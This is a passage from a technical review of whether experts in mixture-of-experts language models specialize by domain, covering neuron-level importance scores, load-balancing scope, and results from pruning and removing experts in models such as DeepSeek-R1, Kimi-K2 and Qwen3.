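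Experts might also specialize in a way of thinking. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) looked for such experts in DeepSeek-R1 in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, an earlier version of their study of word senses. Tokens associated with doubt about a plan, such as "Wait", "bet" and "probably", tended to use the same few experts, including expert 89. But expert 89 was also among the top five for nearly every token in their lists for "approach", "consider" and "work", so the router may simply have chosen it often throughout the text, all of which came from one simulated laboratory.

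### Looking at neurons instead of experts

Zhou and colleagues compared domains directly, and at a finer scale. They scored each neuron $i$ in expert $e$ by how much it adds to the layer's output over all tokens $t$ of a domain's text:

$$I_i^e = \lVert w_i^e \rVert \, \sqrt{\sum_t \bigl[p^e(t)\, a_i^e(t)\bigr]^2}$$

Here $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activity, $p^e(t)$ is the router's weight for its expert (zero if the expert doesn't run), and $w_i^e$ is the vector that the neuron writes. Suppose a neuron's expert runs on two of three tokens, with weights 0.5 and 0.25, and the neuron's activities on those tokens are 2 and 4. Weight times activity is 1 for both tokens, so the square root is 1.41. If the vector has length 3, the score is 4.2.

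They applied this to six models: OLMoE, GLM-4.7-Flash and four generations of Qwen. The text came in nine groups of 128 documents. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had a free-text group and a multiple-choice group, and code had only a free-text group. The researchers split each group in half and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer for each half.

The two halves of one group shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Different groups shared 15% to 24%, and random selections would share 6.25%.

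Part of this difference comes from the format of the text. In Qwen3, averaged over four selection sizes, two halves of one group shared 61% to 67% of their neurons, but free-text and multiple-choice samples of the same subject or language shared only 35%. Content also matters, since the average over all pairs of different groups was lower still, at about 15%. Within a single format, the gap between same-domain and different-domain comparisons was at least 40 percentage points.

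The router alone could have produced this result, since a neuron scores zero when its expert doesn't run. To check this, Zhou and colleagues calculated how much overlap there would be if each expert ranked its neurons the same way for every domain. For example, if an expert supplied ten of the top neurons for medicine and four for code, all four code neurons would be among the ten. Different groups would then share 29% to 49% of their neurons, but they actually share only 15% to 24%. So two domains that use the same expert rely on partly different neurons inside it.

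### The same tokens in every domain

Zhou and colleagues test the vocabulary question most directly in an appendix, where they kept only the token types that occurred in all 18 half-groups and recalculated the scores at those positions.

| Model | All tokens: same domain | All tokens: different domains | Shared tokens: same domain | Shared tokens: different domains | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
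| Qwen3 | 66.1% | 16.3% | 71.7% | 28.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 66.2% | 19.5% | 72.7% | 30.5% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3.6 | 66.4% | 19.3% | 72.8% | 30.1% | 90.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.7% | 75.0% | 33.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8% | 15.2% | 73.6% | 36.3% | 87.8% |
| OLMoE | 74.3% | 23.7% | 85.7% | 48.2% | 73.9% |

Vocabulary explains some of the difference between domains. In OLMoE, the overlap between different domains rose from 23.68% to 48.24%. If vocabulary explained all of it, the overlap would have risen to about 86%, the same-domain figure. By this measure, vocabulary accounts for about a quarter of the gap in OLMoE and 9% to 18% in the other models.

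This is the best available evidence that differences between domains go beyond vocabulary, but it rests on only the 6 to 11 token types that occur in all the groups, which cover between 9% and 16% of positions. These tokens appear in both Chinese prose and program code, so they are probably punctuation marks, digits and line breaks. Content words may behave differently.

The comparison also mixes subject with language and format. A comma in a Chinese multiple-choice question and a comma in Python code differ in all three, and the researchers don't report the shared-token results separately for each pair of groups.

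The third weakness, which matters most here, is that the score combines the router's choice with the neuron's response. The remaining gap could therefore arise inside the experts even if the router sent every comma to the same ones. When the researchers corrected the all-token scores for how often each expert ran, gaps of 27 to 40 points remained, which suggests that much of the difference does arise inside the experts. The dispute depends on how often the router picked different experts for the shared tokens, which the appendix doesn't report.

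### Domain neurons in mixed experts

The findings do suggest how the rival camps could all have measured something real. Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons that made the selection for exactly one of the nine groups, and asked which experts held more of them than expected:

$$F_d^e = \frac{\text{domain } d\text{'s share of the exclusive neurons in expert } e}{\text{domain } d\text{'s share of all exclusive neurons in the layer}}$$

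If medicine has 10% of the exclusive neurons in a layer but 25% of those in one expert, the ratio is 2.5. Experts with a clearly raised ratio for a domain made up 13% to 23% of all experts but held 66% to 83% of that domain's exclusive neurons.

The router chose these experts disproportionately often for their domain. In OLMoE they made up 17% of the experts but received 30% of the domain's routing decisions. (Across experts, the rank correlation between this ratio and routing preference was 0.37 to 0.67, depending on the model. The range of 0.42 to 0.71 in the paper's introduction matches a version of the score without the router's weight.) The same OLMoE experts also received 17% of the routing decisions for other domains, the share expected if the router had no preference.

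Counting routing decisions by domain will therefore show that experts are used more for some domains than for others, as Muennighoff and colleagues found in OLMoE. However, no expert will turn out to serve only one domain. An expert's most frequent tokens will mostly be words that are common in every domain, because these make up much of what it processes.

Lasy and colleagues found something similar by studying the router. For each expert, they took the features that best predicted when the router would choose it and grouped them by meaning. The features fell into many unrelated groups, whereas a domain expert's features should have clustered together. The predictions also got worse when they allowed fewer features per token, so the router seems to combine many small cues.

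This reconciliation is a problem for the domain view. If a domain's neurons sit in experts that also serve other domains, whole experts are too coarse a unit to remove. Zhou and colleagues' attempts to remove neurons belong with the other removal tests.

### Why models give different answers

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* offers training length as the explanation for OpenMoE. There is some reason to doubt this, because Zhou and colleagues found that neuron sets already differed clearly between domains after 20 billion tokens of training, and OpenMoE was trained on more than a trillion.

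Their comparison of saved versions of OLMoE does help explain a related finding, that routing settles early. The ranking of experts by importance hardly changed from one version to the next, with a median correlation of 0.99. The ranking of neurons changed more, with a correlation of 0.94 from one version to the next and only 0.34 between the first and last. An expert can keep receiving much the same tokens while the way it processes them changes a great deal.

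Mixtral's probable origin as a copy of a dense model is a better-supported explanation for its even routing, though the evidence for the origin itself is indirect. Xue and colleagues cite a post on social media. Converting a dense model usually means copying its feed-forward network into every expert, so at first all experts compute the same function $E(x)$. If the weights of the selected experts add up to 1, the layer's output is

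$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\, E(x) = E(x)$$

whichever experts the router picks. Predicting text better then gives the router no reason to prefer one expert to another, and initially only load balancing moves it. The experts have to drift apart before sorting text between them becomes useful.

### Balancing over small and large batches

Load balancing has the strongest experimental support, because the *Demons in the Detail* experiments changed the balancing and kept the model and data the same. The two versions of the loss differ only in which token shares they use, those of a single micro-batch or those of the whole batch:

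$$\text{micro-batch: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} E \sum_{i} f_i^{\,j} P_i^{\,j} \qquad\qquad \text{whole batch: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} E \sum_{i} \bar f_i\, P_i^{\,j}$$

Here $j$ runs over the $N$ micro-batches, and $\bar f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of tokens in the whole batch. Suppose one micro-batch is all code and another all prose, and a router with two experts sends code to expert 1 and prose to expert 2 with near certainty. In each micro-batch one expert gets all the tokens, so the micro-batch loss is 2, the highest possible value. Over the whole batch each expert gets half the tokens, so the loss is 1, the same as for perfect balance, and the division by domain is not penalized.

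Micro-batch balancing leaves more room for experts to specialize by word, because almost every text contains commas, verbs and function words that can be divided among them. Models trained this way could therefore learn to route by token but have little chance to route by domain. This would help explain why so many early studies found token-level patterns.

Whole-batch balancing also improved the models, lowering perplexity in the smallest one from 8.167 to 8.038. The improvement might have come from computing the balancing loss on more tokens, so the researchers also computed it on a random sample of the whole batch, no bigger than a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the whole batch, which shows that the variety of the text matters rather than the number of tokens.

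Even a short period of strict micro-batch balancing at the start of training had a lasting effect on perplexity, which fits the idea that routers settle early. In a longer run, perplexity was 7.383 with micro-batch balancing throughout, 7.199 with near-whole-batch balancing throughout, and 7.283 with a switch from the first to the second after a tenth of the training.

These experiments show that batch scope determines whether domain preferences can form. They don't show whether the router responds to the word, its context or the domain, because the researchers only counted routing decisions and didn't hold vocabulary constant. For instance, Chinese legal, literary and chat text shared many of their most-used experts while code used others, but a router that responded to Chinese characters would produce the same pattern.

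### Why balancing hides what texts share

The second proposition in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* offers a possible reason for the effect of batch scope. It writes each hidden state in a batch as

$$h_i = \mu + \xi_i$$

where $\mu$ is what all the tokens share and $\xi_i$ is what sets token $i$ apart. When the router's scores are small, an expert's softmax value is about $1/E$ plus a term proportional to how far its score lies above the average score. Averaged over the batch, the $\xi_i$ cancel out, and only the effect of $\mu$ remains. Perfect balance therefore requires $\mu$ to raise every expert's score by the same amount:

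$$P\mu \approx c\,(1, 1, \dots, 1)$$

Adding the same number to every score changes neither the softmax output nor the ranking, so whatever the tokens share has no effect on the routing.

Suppose the shared part $\mu$ is (3, 0). If the expert weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), it adds 3 to expert 1's score and nothing to expert 2's, so nearly every token goes to expert 1. If the weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), it adds 3 to both scores, so the choice of expert depends on the second number in the hidden state.

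If a micro-batch holds only code, all its tokens share the feature that marks them as code. Balancing within the micro-batch therefore pushes the router to ignore that feature, and the same happens with medicine or law in the next micro-batch. In a mixed batch, only some tokens are code, so the router may use the feature to distinguish them. The paper instead emphasizes that the shared directions keep changing from one small batch to the next, which prevents the router from finding informative directions.

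The proof covers a simplified balancing loss without the text-prediction loss, so real routers should show the effect only partly. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose training included a balancing loss, tokens became more alike in deeper layers and the router gave less weight to their main shared direction. Two models trained without such a loss, Trinity-Mini and Moonlight, showed no sign of this. But their developers also used a different optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the balancing loss.

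### An experiment that would settle the point

A decisive test would record the router's choices on identical words while changing only the domain. Researchers could write a few hundred neutral passages of about 50 words, such as an account of someone reading a report twice before replying, and place each one after several medical, legal and technical openings. They would then compare which experts the router chose in each layer for the neutral passage.

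The token view predicts that the route through the passage will be about the same after any opening. The domain view predicts that the routes will overlap more after two medical openings than after a medical and a legal one. If experts do narrow jobs, the routes should differ mostly where the opening changes which word is likely to come next.

Some of the medical openings should have few words in common, for example a patient's diary and a journal abstract. Attention carries information about earlier words into later hidden states, so routing that seems to depend on the medical domain might otherwise depend only on earlier words such as "dose" and "tumour".

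To find out why models differ, the researchers would repeat the test on small models that share their data and design but differ in one respect at a time: the scope of load balancing, whether the weights start random or are copied from a dense model, or the length of training. *Demons in the Detail* already has matched pairs of models that differ in the scope of balancing, the smallest with 3.4 billion parameters, so testing that factor would only require running the neutral passages through them.

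## Does keeping only a domain's experts keep the ability?

Engineers who prune experts to save memory often calibrate on one domain and test the smaller model on the same domain. They have run this keep test on models with up to a trillion parameters.

If a model pruned for code still writes good code, the kept experts may be the ones that matter for code, or the model may have had so many redundant experts that a well-chosen half would serve any domain. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to test the pruned model on domains they did not calibrate on, or prune the original model again with different calibration data, but many have done neither.

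### From calibration data to a smaller model

The engineer scores every expert on the calibration data and removes the lowest-scoring quarter or half of the experts in each layer, together with their rows in the router. The router then picks its top $k$ from the remaining experts and rescales their routing weights to add up to 1. The pruned model takes up less memory but does about as much computation per token, because each token still passes through $k$ experts.

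The simplest score is selection frequency, the number of calibration tokens for which expert $j$ is in the top $k$. If $X_j$ is the set of those tokens,

$$\text{frequency}(j) = |X_j|$$

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, proposed averaging the size of the expert's contribution over the same tokens:

$$\text{REAP}(j) = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\,\lVert E_j(x) \rVert$$

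Each term is the router weight times the length of the expert's output vector, which is how Herbst and colleagues measure contribution. The formula is derived from how a layer's output for a token changes when one of the token's experts is removed. The layer loses $g_j E_j$ and gains the output of a substitute $E_i$, whose weight is no larger than $g_j$. Ignoring the rescaling of the other weights, the layer's output changes by at most $g_j(\lVert E_j \rVert + \lVert E_i \rVert)$, which is small if the removed expert had a low weight.

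Suppose a sample has 100 tokens, and two experts have the same weight and output length every time they run:

| Expert | Tokens received (frequency) | Router weight | Output length | REAP score | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 16 |
| B | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 10 |

If only one of the two experts can be kept, ranking by frequency keeps A and ranking by REAP keeps B. Lasby and colleagues use an average to protect experts like B, which rarely run but contribute a lot when they do. However, A contributes more to the sample as a whole, so removing it may disturb more of the model's output.

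Neither score compares domains, so the experts that REAP keeps for medicine may include many that it would keep for anything.

### Early attempts

Lasby and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2022, a different group from those above) gradually removed all but one expert while fine-tuning a model for a single task, and that the model kept its quality on that task. This doesn't show where the ability was originally, because fine-tuning could have trained the last expert to do what the others did.

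Koishekenov and colleagues (2023) pruned NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, without fine-tuning it. They removed experts with little relevance to the languages they wanted to keep, and the method still worked with up to 80% of the experts gone. This fits the evidence that some languages have their own experts.

Sarkar, Lausen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting SMoE Language Models by Evaluating Inefficiencies with Task Specific Expert Pruning*, tested whether the experts kept for a task were any better than those of a small model trained from scratch. They trained small language models with 8 to 128 experts per layer and one active per token, then kept only the experts that ran most often on a task's training data and fine-tuned the pruned models. A model cut from 32 experts to 8 scored 66.7% on a set of yes-or-no questions, while one trained with 8 from the start scored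 67.4%. The pruned models did worse on all six tasks at all three sizes. Choosing experts by frequency may have kept the wrong ones, since merging similar experts gave better results.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Experts are Equal*, tried sets of experts in each layer of Mixtral, rather than scoring experts one by one, and kept the set that best reproduced the layer's original output on the calibration data. Each layer has 8 experts, so there are only 28 ways to keep six and 70 ways to keep four. With 64 experts there are about 1.8 billion billion ways to keep half, so later researchers use shortcuts. Removing two experts per layer from Mixtral lowered average accuracy on general tests by about 2.9 points, and removing four lowered it by about 7.1 points.

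In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure on GPT-OSS-20B to compare mathematical with general calibration data. After calibration on competition mathematics, the pruned model scored 40.8% on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, and 58.5% on MMLU. After calibration on C4, the general web text, it scored 38.9% and 61.7%. The model did better on each test when the calibration data was closer to that test, but only by about two or three points.

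Both pruned models also beat the original, which scored 36.5% and 56.3%. This suggests that the tests did not measure the model's full ability. In *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026) found that the same unpruned model scored 84.0% on MMLU when it could reason before answering. Pruning could have destroyed abilities that Salim and colleagues' tests did not measure.

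### Pruning DeepSeek-R1 with 25 examples

The most informative keep test on an ordinary large model comes from Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*. Their method, EASY-EP, needs only 25 questions from a domain together with the model's own answers. It scores an expert by

$$I(j) = \sum_t g_j(t)\,\lVert E_j(t) \rVert\,\bigl[1 - \cos(h_t, \tilde h_t)\bigr]$$

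where $h_t$ is token $t$'s hidden state before the routed experts and $\tilde h_t$ is the state after the layer has added their output. The bracket gives more weight to tokens that the experts change a lot. If the cosine similarity is 0.99 for one token and 0.80 for another, the second counts 20 times as much. Unlike REAP, the score is a sum, so an expert that runs often gets credit for it.

Dong and colleagues kept 128 of the 256 routed experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. With the experts chosen by their method, the model averaged 66.6% over eight tests, compared with 67.2% for the full model. It averaged 31.6% when they kept the most frequently used experts instead, and 17.4% when they kept random ones.

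They also tested models pruned for mathematics, code or science on the other domains. The scores below are percentages.

| Experts kept | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Medicine (USMLE) | Finance (FinanceIQ) | Operating a computer (AgentBench-OS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 82.1 | 40.5 |
| 128 chosen for mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 58.2 | 3.5 |
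| 128 chosen for code | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 53.0 | 16.0 |
| 128 chosen for science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 57.5 | 4.2 |
| 128 chosen for the domain tested | 79.2 | 61.1 | 70.1 | 91.7 | 78.8 | 37.9 |
| One set of 128 for all domains | 75.9 | 57.6 | 70.4 | 91.2 | 58.0 | 34.2 |
| 128 chosen at random | 8.3 | 21.0 | 35.0 | 57.7 | 0.0 | 7.6 |

This is strong evidence that different experts matter to different domains. Calibrating on mathematics preserved the mathematics score but halved the medical score, while calibrating on medicine preserved the medical score. Losses were also smaller in related subjects, since the model pruned for science kept far more of its medical ability than the one pruned for code. The models pruned for mathematics and code did worse on medicine than the model that kept a random half of the experts, though a different random half might have scored lower.

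For the all-domains row, Dong and colleagues chose which experts to keep by averaging each expert's scores over the domains. The resulting model nearly matched the specially pruned ones on mathematics, science and medicine, so most of the experts needed for these three subjects must fit into the same half of the model. A mathematics-only sample misses some of the experts needed for medicine, but there is room to keep them alongside the mathematical ones. On finance, however, the model scored about 21 points below the one pruned for finance alone.

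The top 16 experts by router weight for mathematics, code and science were largely different, but the top 128 overlapped much more. When Dong and colleagues removed the experts that were in the top 128 for only one domain, that domain's score fell by between 6.6 and 11.8 points, while scores in the other two changed by less than 2.5 points in either direction. Without the experts exclusive to mathematics, the model still solved 67% of the mathematics problems.

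The domains tested are narrow. For mathematics, Dong and colleagues chose experts using the 2023 edition of a competition and tested on the 2024 edition, so the kept experts might suit competition problems more than mathematics in general. The experts chosen using four different collections of competition problems overlapped by more than 84%, but the collections are similar in style.

A low score after deeper pruning may not mean that the removed experts held the domain's knowledge. With only 64 experts per layer chosen for medicine, DeepSeek-R1 scored 26.6% on the medical exam. DeepSeek-V3-0324, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, scored 84.6% after the same cut, down from 87.5%. Dong and colleagues suspect that pruned reasoning models keep their knowledge of a domain but lose the ability to produce long answers.

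### Code models at half size

Lasby and colleagues pruned seven models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2. They calibrated the smaller ones on programming exercises, and added records of tool use and software repair for the two largest. The table shows average scores, in percent, after they removed half the experts in every layer. The multiple-choice average covers eight tests of knowledge and common sense.

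| Model | Code: full model | Code: REAP | Code: frequency | Multiple choice: full model | Multiple choice: REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.8 | 54.1 | 45.2 | 72.1 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0 | 51.5 | 30.8 | 74.7 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6 | 61.9 | 1.0 | 75.0 | 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.1 | 62.4 | 5.6 | 78.0 | 64.3 |

After engineers removed experts from Kimi-K2 but kept the ones for code, the model wrote code almost as well as before, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 87.2% to 63.6%. This looks like what we would expect if experts specialize by domain.

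The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence than they look, because the scores were only slightly higher when Lasby and colleagues calibrated on C4, a dataset of web text, instead of code. Choosing experts for code therefore can't explain most of the loss. Either general knowledge is spread over so many experts that any cut this large harms it, or web text is also a poor guide to which experts are needed for multiple-choice questions.

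The evidence for the other half is stronger. Calibrating on C4, a dataset of web text, made code scores collapse, and several pruned models produced no coherent output and scored 0%. Code evidently needs experts that look unimportant on web text. But a model can also become incoherent after losing a few experts that matter for all text, so these failures may not be specific to code. It would help to know whether the models that failed at code could still write coherent English.

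With only a quarter of its experts removed, Kimi-K2 scored 64.0% on code and 77.3% on the multiple-choice tests, neither much lower than with all its experts.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mosaic Pruning*, describe a similar collapse in Mixtral, which is surprising because Mixtral's router hardly distinguishes between subjects. When they used Lu and colleagues' procedure with C4 and kept four of the eight experts, the pruned model solved 1.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a Python test. Their own method kept 71.3%. It first keeps some generally useful experts, then groups the rest by the kinds of text on which they do well or badly, and keeps one expert from each group.

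They attribute the collapse to the loss of specialists that seldom stand out on general text. However, they calibrated their own method on a mixture of domains, so the advantage could come from the data, the grouping or both. They also ran the older procedure on the mixed data, but report only its results on general tests, where Mixtral's average barely changed (72.8% against 72.7%). They give no code or mathematics scores for the unpruned model. With six experts, the C4-calibrated model scored 82.3% on HumanEval but 14.0% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, which suggests a problem with the scoring of at least one of them.

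Mathematics scores didn't collapse in the same way. With four experts left, the older procedure scored 22.4% on school mathematics, against 28.4% for Mosaic Pruning. It did slightly better than Mosaic Pruning on competition problems (3.8% against 3.0%).

### Is it the subject or the kind of text?

C4 differs from the programming exercises in both subject and format, because each exercise pairs a request with an answer, laid out as a chat. Experts chosen on C4 might therefore be the wrong ones for answering any kind of question.

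Dong and colleagues separated the two factors by keeping half of DeepSeek-R1's experts on the basis of different kinds of calibration data:

| Calibration data | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with the model's own answers | 79.2 | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| The model's answers only | 77.3 | 59.3 | 70.1 |
| Questions only | 66.0 | 50.9 | 70.8 |
| Pretraining text from the same domain | 29.3 | 38.3 | 66.2 |
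| General web text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.9 |

Using pretraining text about mathematics instead of the model's own worked answers lowered its mathematics score by 50 points, although the subject was the same. Using general web text lowered it by another 29 points. In mathematics, the kind of text mattered more than the subject, while in science (where guessing gives 25%) the subject mattered far more. Zhou and colleagues found that free text and multiple-choice questions depend on partly different neurons, which also suggests that the kind of text matters.

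This affects the earlier comparison between domains, because a sample of DeepSeek-R1's mathematics answers contains long chains of reasoning, while a sample of its medical answers may have a quite different form. Some apparent medical experts could be experts for that form. To rule this out, researchers would have to calibrate on mathematical and medical questions that call for answers of the same length and layout.

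How much ability remains also depends on whether the experts are chosen while the model reads or while it writes. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues recorded OLMoE's routing during both. Its routing for different domains was similar while it generated text, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.86, but the correlations they list for reading the calibration data were close to zero. They then removed a quarter of the experts and tested the model on six common-sense tests, which require only reading because the model assigns a probability to each given answer. The average score was 63.6% when they had chosen the experts during reading and 57.3% when they had chosen them during generation, compared with 68.6% for the full model. The difference may arise because OLMoE, a base model not trained to follow instructions, soon drifts off the subject when it writes freely.

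### Experts that no domain seems to need

Salim and colleagues removed increasing numbers of experts from GPT-OSS-20B, using general calibration data, and found that accuracy stayed at the original level until about half were gone. Accuracy followed a similar curve in every subject category they examined. Salim and colleagues suggest that the redundancy comes from the model's structure and has little to do with particular subjects, though they note that general calibration data may favour general experts.

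The language of the text used to choose experts also made little difference when pruning was moderate. Experts chosen on English text worked about as well across seven test languages, including English, Arabic and Japanese, as experts chosen on each language's own text. With heavier pruning, choosing experts on a language other than the test language began to reduce performance. This is consistent with the NLLB-200 result, because a model with spare experts can keep the ones for other languages until pruning becomes severe.

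*MoNE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) found an even smaller loss. They removed experts that had low router weights and whose outputs hardly varied from token to token, and replaced each with its average output. An expert that always adds nearly the same vector can't be storing many separate facts, so a constant can replace it. After they replaced a quarter of the experts in Qwen2-57B-A14B, average accuracy over nine tests fell by only 0.14 points. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the experts that ran most often or whose outputs varied most were the same in all three tasks they compared, which is evidence for a shared core of experts rather than a separate set for each domain.

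These results come mostly from tests with short answers, which can hide serious damage. Lasby and colleagues showed this with a method that merges similar experts by averaging their weights. Applied to half of Qwen3-30B-A3B, it scored higher than REAP on multiple-choice questions (54.2% against 50.3%), but only 0.8% on creative writing, where REAP scored 71.8% and the original model 81.1%. Zhang and colleagues left out code and difficult mathematics, arguing that compressed models often need extra training for them.

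A model can also use experts that a domain doesn't need. Li and Liu (2026), in *Unlocking Every Expert in Domain-Specific Training*, fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics and found that the router still sent a substantial share of the work to experts with low REAP scores. Removing those experts afterwards reduced accuracy only slightly on average.

To use this spare capacity, Li and Liu replaced the half of the experts that scored lowest for mathematics with copies of the other half before fine-tuning. They added small random changes so that the copies could diverge. After the same training, the model averaged 46.4% on six competitions, compared with 43.0% without the replacement. This suggests that the discarded experts were less useful than average for learning mathematics. It doesn't show that they served another domain, because Li and Liu tested each model only on the domain they had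 trained it for.

### One model, several answers

GPT-OSS-20B looks highly redundant in Salim and colleagues' tests. But when Kapusuzoglu and colleagues let the same model reason at length and removed only a quarter of its experts, they found large performance losses that depended on how they scored the experts.

| Score used to choose experts | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Graduate science (GPQA) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
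|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 76.7 | 64.5 | 84.0 |
| REAP | 73.3 | 47.7 | 77.4 |
| Total router weight | 46.7 | 56.9 | 80.3 |
| MESA | 63.3 | 65.5 | 79.5 |
| Random | 33.3 | 49.8 | 74.8 |

MESA, the paper's own method, measures how much of each domain's router weight would be lost with the experts marked for removal. It then raises the scores of the experts that the worst-hit domain uses, and repeats this 20 times over six domains. The 18-point gap in science between MESA and REAP therefore comes from how they score experts, not from calibrating on different subjects, and it doesn't identify a set of science experts. REAP did no better than random removal on this test.

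Kapusuzoglu and colleagues blame the model's load balancing, which they say used a loss weight of 0.9, compared with about 0.01 or less in other models. The router spreads its probability almost evenly over the experts for every token, which they call over-dispersed routing. Its entropy is 91% of the maximum, compared with 74% for Mixtral. Experts still receive a slightly larger share of tokens from some domains than from others, but averaging across domains can hide this. For example, an expert that receives 3.8% of mathematics tokens and 2.4% of code tokens averages 3.1%, which is an even share among 32 experts.

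Over-dispersion can't be the whole reason a general score overlooks a domain's experts. Gemma 4, a Google model, has much more concentrated routing, at about 69% of the maximum. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues pruned a quarter of its experts with REAP, the model's science score fell from 71.2% to 53.5%, and its competition mathematics score fell from 75.6% to 35.6%. With MESA, it lost only about three points on each. In their abstract, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues nevertheless limit this kind of trade-off to over-dispersed models.

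The experiments also suggest that perplexity on ordinary text, which many engineers use to judge pruned models, is a poor measure of how much of a model's ability survives. In GPT-OSS-20B, removing experts at random improved perplexity from 126 to 41 but cut the score on competition mathematics by more than half.

### Cutting across experts

All of these methods keep or discard whole experts. Zhou and colleagues found that a domain's neurons are spread over mixed experts, so they pruned neurons instead. One version of their method scales the importance scores so that each domain has equal influence, combines the scores, and keeps the highest-ranked neurons in a layer regardless of which expert they belong to, so one expert may keep most of its neurons and another very few.

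With 75% of the neurons left, the six models kept 91% to 98% of their original performance on average. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 2.91 points higher over eleven tasks than it did with REAP.

The gain fits the idea that domains are organized at the level of neurons, but almost any finer method would have an advantage. Even if no neuron specialized in a subject, each expert would probably have some weak neurons, and removing those would do less harm than removing an entire expert. Zhou and colleagues also chose one set of neurons for all domains, so the comparison doesn't test whether a single domain can be extracted. They could test this by selecting neurons for medicine alone and comparing that model with one of the same size made of whole medical experts. If neurons are the better unit, the model built from selected neurons should keep more medical ability and lose more legal ability than the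 other.

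## Does disabling experts remove an ability?

A model may answer medical questions well with only its medical experts, and still answer them well when those experts are removed. Suppose experts A and B have both learned the same drug doses, and the router usually selects A. The model can still give those doses if we keep A and remove B, or if we remove A, because the router then selects B. Keeping only certain experts tests whether they are enough for an ability, while removing them tests whether the ability depends on them. We can't infer the result of one test from the other.

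The table below gives invented scores for such a model. The experts removed in the last column are non-medical, but they match the medical ones in number, layers and tokens processed.

| Hypothetical score | Nothing removed | Medical experts removed | Equally busy other experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 80 | 77 | 76 |
| Law | 75 | 72 | 72 |
| Code | 60 | 58 | 57 |

Suppose the same model also scores 78 on medicine when only its medical experts are left. It passes the keep test, yet deleting those experts lowers its medicine score by three points, less than deleting other busy experts does. An engineer who deleted them to remove the model's medical knowledge would have failed.

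Suppose deleting the medical experts had lowered medicine to 45 and left every other number in the table unchanged. Medicine would have lost 35 points, 31 more than in the control run, while law would have lost 3 points in both runs. The deletion would then have selectively removed medical ability. If all three scores had instead fallen close to zero, the deletion would have broken something that every subject needs, although the medical score alone would look like even stronger evidence of selective removal.

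Evidence of selective removal must therefore include a large loss in the target domain, small losses elsewhere, and a control run that removes other experts that are used equally often. The loss must also persist when the model is given a few worked examples in the prompt or a short round of training. If either brings the medicine score back to 75, the knowledge was still in the model.

DeepSeek-R1 behaves partly like the invented model. Its mathematics score held when Dong and colleagues kept only the half of its experts they had chosen for mathematics, but it still solved two thirds of the problems when they removed the experts exclusive to mathematics.

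If a model needs only one of experts A and B for a task, deleting both would show that they matter, but deleting either one alone would not. *Who Does What in Deep Learning* (2025) takes such combinations into account when scoring all 256 experts in Mixtral on arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling capital cities. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an expert's effect over many combinations of removed experts. In the example, removing A matters only when B is already gone. That is the case in half of the possible orders of removal, so each expert gets half the credit. Deleting experts one at a time would give both a score of zero.

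### Removals that damage every subject

Removing very few experts can ruin a model. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 8.70 to 59.86. When they removed three random experts instead, perplexity averaged 8.71 over five runs.

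To find these "super experts", they recorded the largest value in each expert's output. An expert qualifies if its value is in the top 0.5% of all experts and above a tenth of the highest value in the model, and the expert is in a layer where extreme values build up. In Qwen3, the four highest values are 744, 540, 430 and 63.5. A tenth of the highest is 74.4, so the first three qualify.

The layer adds these extreme outputs to the hidden state, where they persist through nearly all later layers. The attention layers depend on them. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the earlier tokens even when none is useful, so models learn to put the surplus on a few "sink" tokens, often the first in the text. Su and colleagues found that these sinks collapse when the super experts are removed.

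The table gives scores in percent. The two tests are competition mathematics and graduate science for DeepSeek-R1, and school mathematics and MMLU for the others.

| Model | Super experts | Mathematics: full model | Super experts removed | Random experts removed | Knowledge: full model | Super experts removed | Random experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 89.6 | 42.4 | 89.8 | 77.8 | 56.0 | 77.8 |
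| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 37.8 | 9.8 | 37.4 | 55.0 | 41.8 | 55.1 |
| Mixtral | 1 | 57.3 | 24.3 | 58.2 | 67.8 | 42.5 | 68.1 |
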